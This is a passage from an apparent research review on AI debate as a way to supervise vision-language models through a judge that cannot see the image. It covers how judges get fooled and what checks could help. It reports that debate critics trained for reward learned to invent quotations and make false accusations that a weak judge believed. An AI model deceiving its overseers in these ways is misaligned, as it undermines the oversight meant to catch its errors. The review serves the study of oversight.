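Adhikari and Lapata also compare how often each model wins with how often it is right. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right and "evasive" if it wins less often, though neither term implies intent. In debate, win rates generally rose with accuracy, and a line fitted to the results was close to the line where the two are equal. The exception was LLaVA-OneVision, which won less on the datasets where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right.

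A consultant's advantage probably comes from having the only answer with an explanation. In tests by Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations made sighted judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in their average ability to tell them apart. Ordinary justifications had about the same effect as arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques. With explanations added, a judge accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without them. In a debate, both answers have explanations, so much of this effect should cancel out.

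Equal win rates and accuracy are still a weak sign that the judge can tell when a debater is wrong. Qwen is right in 73 percent of its MME debates with Molmo-O. Suppose a judge ignored the arguments and declared Qwen the winner in a random 73 percent of them. Each model's win rate would then match its accuracy exactly, but the judge would be right in only

$$0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61$$

of the debates. It would have noticed that Qwen is generally better without recognising a single one of Qwen's mistakes.

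### Mistakes that never reach the judge

The judge only hears about questions on which the models disagree. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64 percent of the questions, both wrong on 4 percent, and disagree on the other 32 percent. If the judge is right in 60.5 percent of the debates, the overall accuracy is

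$$0.64 + 0.605 \times 0.32 \approx 0.834.$$

A judge that is right in 60.5 percent of debates therefore adds 3.4 points to the accuracy of either model alone. Even a perfect judge could not exceed 96 percent accuracy, because the models never debate the remaining 4 percent of questions.

If the mistakes are correlated, there is less to gain. For two models with the same error rate $e$, a correlation $\rho$ between their errors and a judge that is right in a share $j$ of debates, the gain over either model is

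$$(2j - 1)\,e(1-e)(1-\rho).$$

The table applies this to the two models above, with figures in percent.

| Correlation | Models disagree | Both wrong | Accuracy with this judge | Accuracy with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 | 83.4 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 8 | 82.5 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 12 | 81.7 | 88 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 80.8 | 84 |

A correlation of 0.25 is close to what the real debaters show. On MME, Qwen2.5-VL is wrong on 17.1 percent of questions and LLaVA-OneVision on 25.4 percent, and they disagree on 26.3 percent. On yes/no questions these figures determine how often both are wrong, which is

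$$\frac{17.1 + 25.4 - 26.3}{2} \approx 8.1 \text{ percent.}$$

If Qwen's and LLaVA's errors were independent, they would overlap on only 4.3 percent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.23, and LLaVA also makes almost half of Qwen's mistakes. The two models could not expose these shared mistakes by arguing with each other. In the other five pairings, joint errors are 1.4 to 1.9 times as common as they would be if the models' errors were independent.

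By the same figures, the judge would have to be right in about 66 percent of this pair's debates just to match the 82.9 percent accuracy Qwen reaches on its own. Both models are right on 65.6 percent of the questions. If the judge were right in 60.5 percent of their debates, overall accuracy would be 81.5 percent.

On multiple-choice questions with more than two options, two models can give different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two text models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. If vision-language models behave similarly, more than half of their joint mistakes would not be debated because the models would agree. In the rest, the models would defend two different wrong answers, and the judge could be right only by rejecting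 both.

Disagreements between models can still hold useful information. *Hidden Clones* (2026) ran 17 vision-language models on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. The best model scored 86.3 percent, and a weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7. Choosing the right answer whenever at least one model gave it would have scored 95.1. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, partly because five of the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family and made the same mistakes. A judge that weighs the models' reasons might answer those questions correctly.

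### What the scoring rules reward

Since the judge cannot compare a premise with the image, it depends heavily on whether debaters contradict themselves. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose one debater is right and one is wrong, the right one stays consistent with its own description with probability $c_r$, and the wrong one does so with probability $c_w$. The judge picks the consistent debater if there is only one and otherwise tosses a coin. If the two probabilities are independent, the judge is right with probability

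$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_r - c_w}{2}.$$

This judge needs only a 21-point gap in consistency to be right 60.5 percent of the time. Right debaters could have 90 percent consistency, for example, and wrong ones 69 percent. The judge would not have to assess any visual claims, but it would lose its advantage against debaters that are equally consistent whether they are right or wrong.

The debaters in this experiment were not very coherent. In the sample debate that Adhikari and Lapata print, the two Molmo models look at a map and argue about whether Georgia has more hospital beds per million people than New Jersey. Darker states have more beds, so the judge only needs to know which state is darker. One debater says Georgia in the first round and New Jersey in the second, while the other does the reverse. Each therefore supports its opponent's case in one of the rounds. Stronger models would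 probably stick to one account, right or wrong, and give the judge fewer contradictions to find.

A false description passes the check if the model's argument is consistent with it. If a model sees the blue umbrella below the black one when it is beside it, it can repeat the error in both its description and its argument, and the two will agree. The check also allows omissions, because the instructions permit a premise to add information that does not contradict the description. The openings of the two canal descriptions, for example, would not conflict with any claim about umbrellas. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge, and suggest giving future judges partial access to the image.

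The credibility score could make informativeness bias worse, because it favours premises with more detail, which a debater can invent. The judge must also give a low score to any premise that comes from the debater's description rather than directly from the image, but it cannot tell which premises these are.

A sample verdict shows that the judge did not always follow its own rules. The question is whether there are fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counts two gray cars and one minivan and wrongly concludes that two is less than one. The other says that one of the two gray "cars" is a tandem bicycle. The judge gives the second debater's premises only 2 out of 3 for acceptability, which should eliminate them, but then says they have high scores in every respect and rules in that debater's favour. It also marks down the first debater because its description mentions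 only clouds and sky. The first debater's own counts already make the answer no, so the judge could have decided without any of this scoring.

### Comparisons the experiment needs

Three further judges would show where the 59 percent comes from. One would read only the question and the two answers, to measure what the judge already knows or can guess. Another would also read the descriptions but not the arguments, to show what two rounds of debate add. A third, of similar ability, would see the image, to show how much worse the judge does without it. The published paper and its appendices don't report results for any of these judges.

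Comparing debate with consultancy cannot replace the missing comparisons, because debate adds a second description, a second answer and a second set of arguments all at once. The judge's verdicts were also longer, averaging about 730 to 760 tokens after debates and 580 to 620 after consultancy, so some of the improvement may come from the judge reasoning for longer.

The judge-only comparison matters most for MMMU, for the reasons given above. On MME, where many questions ask about what is visible in a photograph, comparing the descriptions with the arguments would be more informative. If the judge did as well from two descriptions alone, dropping the debate and having two models describe the image with the question's topic in mind would save compute.

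No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer debaters. Later systems in which models debate about images have other aims. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) seeks better answers from a group of models, some of which handle only one kind of input. Some models propose solutions, while others check those solutions and give feedback. The paper reports gains of 2 to 7 percent over earlier debate systems but does not test supervision by a blind judge. In *iMAD* (2025), the judge sees the image on visual questions and is told to evaluate the arguments against it, so the results cannot show what a judge could do from the transcript alone.

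### How capable the judge has to be

The judge in these debates was probably a better reasoner than the models it supervised. Experiments from 2026 show how much this can matter, though all of them used text.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges weaker than the debaters. A model called the proposer solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution and argues its case, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic present. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so the researchers could check every solution automatically.

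They measured the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed the verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking or only summarised what the debaters said. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

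| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

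Debate helped in three of the five pairings, cutting the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. This kind of improvement matters most in a supervisor. The size of the gain depends partly on the prompt, as the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. Both conditions were missing in the two pairings where debate failed. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or to separate the effect of either from that of general ability, since debate worked for the most capable models.

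A summary of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a program has to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total $s$. The program rejected only totals below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. After the critic pointed this out, the judge worked through the case $n = 3$, $s = 3$, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. The judge had accepted the same program without the critic. In the second example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection, claiming that the code handled zero as a special case. It could have confirmed that the code contained no such case by reading a few lines.

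Argument after the critic's first message made little difference. In the pairings where debate helped, judges that read only the solution and that message agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges that read the full debate. If this holds for images, the second round in Adhikari and Lapata's protocol may not be worth running.

Extra rounds can help when the debaters are being trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They then weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. During training, this judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the solver could answer the critic, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. With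 the stronger judge, letting the solver reply brought no advantage.

The weaker judge was also easy to fool. Critics learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them even though it could read the solution. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. The four vision-language models were not trained to win debates, so their false claims were presumably errors rather than learned tactics. A blind judge would have even less protection against debaters trained to win.

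*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and the judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. After reading it, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

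In the same study, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is not far above chance, while consultancy did not help them. They started below 50 percent because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic.

Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to start from a false belief, much as a blind judge might start with wrong expectations about a scene. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, which still left it wrong about four times in five.

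Expanding panels of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were wrong. These results favor mixing models when using several blind judges, or counting their votes without letting them confer.

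Judges in the code and mathematics experiments could read the disputed work, and those in Carro's study could draw on what they already knew. A capable judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails at $n = 3$ by tracing the program, but even the most capable blind judge can check a debater's claim that the blue umbrella is below the black one only against other statements. Debaters in the experiments with hidden articles could at least quote from the text. Adhikari and Lapata's debaters had no comparable way to show the judge part of the image, so the judge could check their reasoning but had to trust their reports of what they saw.

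## Evidence a blind judge can check

A judge in a text debate can confirm some of what a debater reports without reading the source. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate helped a judge who could not see the article under discussion. The debaters could quote the article, and a software tool checked whether each quoted passage appeared in it. The study also included college-level questions with images, but the judge saw those images too, so that part did not test a blind judge.

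Quotations do not guarantee a good verdict. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued from quoted evidence and the judge could question them between turns. Kenton and colleagues report that debate worked in that study with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. A debater can also quote accurately and still steer the judge away from the passage that matters. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc attribute many of the judges' errors in the 2023 study's consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

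A verified quotation shows that the quoted words are in the article, but a blind judge has no equally simple way to check whether something is in an image.

### Why a description is not a quotation

A program can check a quotation without understanding it, by searching for the quoted words in the source text. It can't check "The blue umbrella is under the black umbrella" against the canal photograph this way, because the photograph contains only pixels. Someone has to decide which pixels belong to an umbrella, where one umbrella ends and what counts as "under", so checking the sentence takes the same ability to interpret the image as writing it.

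Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) foresaw this problem when they introduced the protocol in *AI safety via debate*. They let debaters reveal small parts of material that is too large to show the judge, and warned that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". No argument helps a judge decide whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin, and the judge in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment was in the same position.

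Zhang and colleagues offer a more exact standard, though they study written claims rather than images. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. In their example, a language model declares a conference schedule free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet $J$ requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least $1/J$. Asking the model to clarify its reasoning does not count as evidence, though it may suggest what to check next.

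Suppose that, whatever the earlier results, a false claim passes each check with probability at most $b$ and a true claim passes with probability $c$. A judge who accepts only claims that pass all $n$ checks then accepts a false claim with probability at most $b^n$ and a true one with probability $c^n$. With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.95$, five checks accept at most about 3 percent of false claims but only 77 percent of true ones. Adding checks rejects more false claims, but it also gives true claims more chances to fail because someone made a mistake.

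A blind judge can use several kinds of check instead of quotations. These differ mainly in how small $b$ is and whether anyone knows its value.

### Asking the describer again

A follow-up question is the easiest check to run, and it can repair an omission. If neither description mentions the umbrellas, the judge can ask where they are. Follow-up questions help much less with a misreport. A describer that consistently misperceives the blue umbrella will repeat the mistake whenever the judge asks, so the false claim always passes and $b$ is 1.

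The answers may also be less accurate than the original description. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, GPT-4o described images well but struggled with the back-and-forth requests that harder tasks often required. Participants still had high trust in the system and used it to identify medicines, confirm dosages and check food for allergens.

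A describer can also answer from its own earlier text without using the image again. Vision-language models often write phrases such as "let me check the figure again" while reasoning. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues test whether the models really do check. They let a model reason about an image, replace it with one that looks similar but has different content, and see whether the model notices. They built 800 pairs of images for the test, and their subtitle calls visual re-examination an "illusion". A blind judge should therefore give no weight to a describer's claim to have looked again. It would do better to ask the describer in a new conversation that contains the image but not the earlier description.

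Asking a model again in a new conversation can expose unstable answers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives an example in which Gemini answered that the clothes in a photograph did not really match. When asked instead whether they went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination. A judge that received both answers would have reason not to rely on either.

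Questioning is not always a reliable check, even without images. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam problems. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that did not change under questioning were more accurate than the rest.

A question is more useful when the judge can compare the reply with something the describer did not supply. *SPICA* (2024) describes a system that lets blind viewers explore a video through added descriptions of its frames and objects. One participant could hear only one person on the soundtrack, so he was confused when a description mentioned a second. He checked the descriptions of neighbouring frames, found that they mentioned only one person, and concluded that the first description was probably wrong.

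### Comparing several descriptions

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) reports that blind people often prefer to check a description by running the same picture through several apps, and that they tend to trust the systems too much. Checking is difficult without such a comparison. In an earlier experiment described in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), blind and low-vision participants used an object recogniser on groceries such as cans and bags of chips. They identified only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the packages had similar shapes and sizes.

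People also fall back on what they already know. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, points out that people using this strategy have the least basis for independent judgment when they most need it. A model acting as a blind judge has the same difficulty with an unusual photograph.

Chen and colleagues tested whether having several descriptions of an image helps blind and low-vision people spot unreliable claims. They recruited 15 participants who already used image-description tools and chose nine difficult images, including charts, blurry photographs and pictures that invite opinions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times. For each image, a participant got a single description, a list of all nine, or a merged version with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the merged versions from the text of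 the descriptions. Participants had four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

The table shows what they pointed out. Each column covers 45 viewings, three per participant.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative statements flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
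| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues report that people flagged 4.9 times as many claims as unreliable with the merged version as with a single description, counting false alarms and opinions. The number of factual errors they flagged rose from 7 to 63, while the share of false alarms among factual and speculative flags fell from 22 to 12.5 percent. The participants had therefore not simply become more suspicious of every claim.

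The ninefold rise still overstates how much better people got at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. A fairer test would compare the share of errors people catch in the same description when they see it alone and when they also see the other eight.

With the merged version, participants relied almost entirely on disagreement, which prompted 112 of their 118 flags. With a single description, they most often objected to missing detail, and sometimes to tentative wording. One participant considered the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it "sounded more factual", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Model judges that prefer confident detail make a similar mistake.

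Differences between models' descriptions can also cast doubt on a correct statement. One participant flagged a mention of Romania on a map because only some models had included it, but Romania was there. A blind judge should therefore treat an omission differently from a contradiction. Two descriptions conflict if one has "beside" where the other has "below", but not if one of them simply leaves out the position.

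Agreement is the more dangerous signal, because it can make a shared error look well supported. One participant felt "pretty secure" about the points on which all the models agreed. Suppose something about the image misleads every model in 30 percent of the cases where an answer is wrong. In the other 70 percent, each describer repeats the mistake independently with probability 0.1. The chance that $k$ describers all repeat it is

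$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1^k.$$

One describer misses 37 percent of the wrong answers and two miss about 31 percent, but adding more describers cannot bring the figure below 30 percent.

Repeated descriptions by the same model deserve less weight than descriptions by different models. In one example, the merged text listed the top of a coffee table as marble in 56 percent of descriptions, glass in 33 percent and wood in 11 percent. In the version that named its sources, marble came from all three GPT runs and two of the Gemini runs, wood from the remaining Gemini run, and glass from all three Claude runs. Because runs of the same model mostly agreed, the nine descriptions are closer to three independent sources than to nine, which a judge could not tell from the percentages alone.

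Merging the descriptions may matter less for a model than it did for these participants. Thirteen of the fifteen found the list of nine too much to take in, because a screen reader presents text in sequence and so they had to remember earlier descriptions. A language model can process all nine at once, and reading the originals avoids any mistakes made in merging them.

The participants could also think of checks that a text-only judge cannot make. When descriptions of a medicine bottle disagreed about whether it was square or round, one participant said he could tell by holding it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) recounts an experiment in which ImageExplorer, a system for exploring layered descriptions of an image by touch, made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. For a text-only judge, the nearest equivalent is a test or tool that does not depend on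 what the describer says.

### Testing a describer with altered images

Someone who alters an image knows what has changed, so they can test a describer without trusting it. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* (Liang, Wei and Zheng, 2026) builds a game for groups of vision-language models around altered images. A language model identifies which objects matter to the question, and an image editor changes one of them. For example, if the question is how many clear glasses are on a table, the editor turns one into a red cup. Automatic checks reject edited images that look unnatural or differ too much from the original.

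One model then receives the edited image and the others receive the original. Each describes its image, and they vote on which one has the edited image. They look for contradictions, wrong details, vague language and differences from the other descriptions, while the model with the edited image tries to avoid detection. After the vote removes that model, the others write the final answer together.

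The game improved the accuracy of both models tested, but it helped the stronger one less. On MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.0 percent alone, 47.4 after an ordinary debate with a judge and 50.3 after the game. InternVL3-14B scored 59.8, 60.2 and 60.7 under the same three conditions. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture, ordinary debate lowered Qwen's accuracy from 87.4 to 85.2 percent, while the game raised it to 88.4.

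Every model in the game sees an image, so these results do not show that a blind judge could detect a bad describer. Liang and colleagues present the hidden player as a stand-in for a model that hallucinates, but its reports differ from the others' because it sees an edited image. Even if it describes that image perfectly, the others should vote it out. If the others all misread the same detail of the original image, the vote will not reveal the error.

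A blind judge could use altered images more directly. Suppose the dispute is whether a red car is to the left or right of a tree. Mirroring the photograph with ordinary software swaps left and right, and the judge can rely on this without seeing either version. In each round, the judge tosses a coin to choose the original or the mirror image, sends it to the describer in a new conversation, and asks where the car is.

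The judge does not know the correct answer for the original, so it uses the first reply only as a reference for later ones. Each later reply should match the first if the judge sends the same version and reverse it if the judge sends the other. A describer that cannot tell the versions apart will give the expected reply half the time, so $b$ is one half for each later round, and the chance of passing nine later rounds is 1 in 512. The judge therefore knows how likely this check is to expose a describer that is guessing, which it does not know for a follow-up question.

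Passing would show that the describer can detect the difference, but not that it names the sides correctly, because a describer that always swaps left and right would pass every round. Testing it on a few pictures with known answers would reveal this error.

Mirroring the photograph does not help with the umbrellas, because the lower one stays lower. Turning it upside down would swap top and bottom but would also make "under" ambiguous. The judge could ask an editing model to move one umbrella, but it could not see whether the model did. Altered images are therefore most useful when simple software can make a change with a predictable effect on the answer.

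### Text readers and object detectors

The closest thing to a quotation from an image that a blind judge can get is the printed text a program reads from it. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (2024) used such a program to let a text-only version of ChatGPT debate about memes. The researchers extracted a meme's words, removed them from the picture, and had LLaVA describe what remained. ChatGPT received both the words and the description, so an error in LLaVA's description would not change the meme's words.

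A blind judge can compare a text reader's output with a debater's claim character by character. Chen and colleagues list reading "6mg" as "8mg" among the mistakes that vision-language models make, and a text reader could expose this mistake if it read the label correctly. It would also have to report where the text was to show which of two bottles the label belonged to.

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and returns the box's coordinates, which a language model can compare by arithmetic. If the box for the blue umbrella is entirely below the box for the black one, the blue umbrella is lower in the picture. It may not be underneath the black one, though, because an umbrella closer to the camera can also appear lower in a photograph. Two-dimensional boxes do not distinguish these cases.

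A tool's advantage over a describer is that someone can measure its error rates beforehand on labelled pictures, and it never reads the answer under dispute. Suppose a detector reports an umbrella in 90 percent of photographs that contain one and in 5 percent of those that do not. A report of an umbrella then multiplies the odds that there is one by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18.$$

A judge that started at even odds should be about 95 percent confident that there is an umbrella if the detector finds one. If the detector finds none, the judge should put the chance that there is one at about 10 percent.

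These rates are averages, but Zhang and colleagues require their bound to hold for each false claim, whatever the model does. A detector that is right about 95 percent of photographs without an umbrella may still fail on almost every one that contains a beach parasol or a lampshade. Debaters trained to win would have a reason to learn which objects confuse it. The factor of 18 is also correct only if the detector's mistakes are independent of the describer's, and they may not be if both learned from similar photographs.

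### Showing the judge a few pixels

A single pixel can serve as a direct quotation from an image. Its position and colour are numbers, so a text-only judge can read them and software can check them against the original file. Irving and colleagues tested debate with this kind of evidence on handwritten digits from MNIST. Two agents saw the digit, and one claimed its true label while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The agents could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose to reveal misleading pixels.

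The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The table compares its accuracy on random pixels with the honest agent's win rate in debate, both as percentages.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Commitment made a large difference because the honest agent then knew which claim to disprove. If the digit is a 7 and the liar has claimed a 1, a single pixel from the far left of the top bar is strong evidence against the 1. If the liar can switch to another digit later, the honest agent has to use its few pixels to rule out several alternatives. The comparison was also demanding because the liar won an image if any of the nine false labels beat the true one.

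It was particularly easy for a lying agent to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agents could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest agent could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Written descriptions have a similar limitation, because they mostly list what is present. To test an invented detail, a blind judge has to ask specifically whether anything is missing.

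The experiment compares debate with random pixels, so it does not show how much the opponent contributed. A digit with 150 inked pixels has about 14 billion possible sets of six. If only one in a million of them misled the judge, a dishonest agent would still have about 14,000 to choose from, all made of genuine pixels. An opponent can hinder this strategy, but so might training the judge to expect chosen pixels. Measuring the opponent's contribution requires comparing debate with a single agent that selects all the pixels, and training the judge on evidence that agents have selected.

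Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, which is closer to a blind judge's situation. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language about which it is. They can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each can reveal one pixel per debate.

The debaters can reveal only one pixel, but most claims can be settled without it. In Irving and colleagues' example, the honest debater marks a thin rectangle and claims that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If the liar disputes a colour, the honest debater can reveal the pixel and win. If the liar doesn't dispute the claim, the judge can treat it as conceded. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games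 between people who knew how to play, but left formal experiments to later work.

A text-only judge could follow this kind of debate, since it would receive only words, coordinates and a colour. In the umbrella example, the debaters might agree on the outline of the black umbrella but disagree about whether a particular point below it is blue. Checking the pixel would settle this. The judge would still have to rely on the debaters' arguments to decide whether the blue belongs to an umbrella, a coat or the water, so the protocol works only if a false interpretation eventually leads to a false claim about some pixel.

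Counting questions suit this approach better. Irving and colleagues explain how a debate could establish the number of primes below a very large number. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the opponent points to a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

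The same method could settle how many people are in a photograph of a crowd. If a grid divides the photograph into 1,024 squares, ten rounds of halving narrow the dispute to one square. Until then, the judge only has to check that the two halves add up to the claimed total. Someone must still look at the last square, but a person, a detector or a small vision model could do that without understanding the whole scene. The debaters would need a rule for people who cross a boundary, such as counting each person where the top of the head appears. The method would not work for the question about the umbrellas, because the relation between two objects is not a sum of what each square contains.

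## Training vision models on a blind judge's verdicts

A blind judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts train the model it judges. Training makes accepted answers more common, whether or not they are true. As the model stops giving answers the judge rejects, its remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the judge accepts.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $x$. Someone samples many answers, keeps those the judge accepts and trains the model to reproduce them. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again as the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer, the odds of a right answer become

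$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Let $\alpha$ be 0.95 and $\beta$ be 0.05 when the description reports the disputed fact correctly, so each round of training multiplies the odds by 19. When the description misreports the fact, the two values swap and each round divides the odds by 19. The table shows results for a model that starts out right 70 percent of the time, when descriptions misreport the fact on 5 percent of questions. All figures except the number of rounds are percentages.

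| Rounds of training | Accuracy where the description is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 97.8 | 10.9 | 93.5 | 66 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 94.9 | 93 |

Training raises the model's overall accuracy from 70 to 95 percent. But where the description was wrong, the model was usually right before training and has now learned the describer's mistake. Although the judge has not changed, it now accepts 93 percent of the model's wrong answers. Testing the judge before training would therefore greatly overstate how many mistakes it catches afterwards.

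The example assumes that the model can learn each question separately. On new images, the model would repeat only mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a describer's tendency to describe every animal as having four legs.

### Learning from the judge's explanations

Adhikari and Lapata used their blind judge's verdicts to fine-tune, or further train, existing vision-language models. After each debate or consultancy, the judge model received the question, the descriptions and its own verdict. It turned the premises and observations that supported the verdict into a short explanation, or reasoning trace. The traces averaged a little over 100 tokens, far fewer than the verdicts. The vision-language model then learned to produce the trace from the image and the question.

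The researchers used traces from every debate, including those the judge got wrong. The judge was right about 59 percent of the time, so roughly 3,500 of the 8,659 debate traces support a wrong answer. Some traces probably contradict each other, because the judge rules separately on each pair of models that disagree, and a split among four models over a yes/no question produces three or four such pairs.

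To test each model, Adhikari and Lapata held out one of the three benchmarks and trained on traces from the other two. A model tested on MME's yes/no questions, for example, was trained only on traces from MMMU and MathVista, so it could not raise its score by memorising verdicts on the test questions. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL had taken part in the debates, while LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL had not. The table gives accuracy over all three benchmarks, in percent.

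| Model | Before training | After consultancy traces | After debate traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from MME, which supplies 63 percent of the questions. After training on debate traces, LLaVA-OneVision gained 10.8 points on MME, 3.0 on MMMU and 1.7 on MathVista.

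Training on consultancy traces lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MME from 69.1 to 59.3 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL's on MathVista from 70.3 to 58.5 percent. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on MathVista fell from 56.7 percent to 47.6 percent after training on consultancy traces and to 53.0 percent after training on debate traces, the only case in which debate traces made a model worse.

The gains do not seem to have come mainly from correct verdicts. The judge was right about 53 percent of the time after consultancy, averaged over the four consultants, yet consultancy traces gave LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL around nine tenths of the gain they got from debate traces, and gave Qwen2.5-VL about half. On MME, each of these models scored within a point of its debate result when trained on consultancy traces. LLaVA-OneVision scored 85.4 percent with debate traces and 84.9 with consultancy traces, Qwen2-VL scored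 87.8 and 88.5, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.4 and 87.5.

This suggests that much of the benefit came from practice at reasoning before answering. But consultancy produced twice as many traces as debate, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. At the accuracies above, consultancy supplied about 9,200 traces with right answers and debate about 5,100, so the models trained on consultancy saw more correct explanations as well as more wrong ones. The drops in MathVista scores also suggest that the quality of the traces matters for some tasks. Separating the two effects would require training on equal numbers of traces and comparing the judge's verdicts with randomly chosen ones.

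### Better scores without training images

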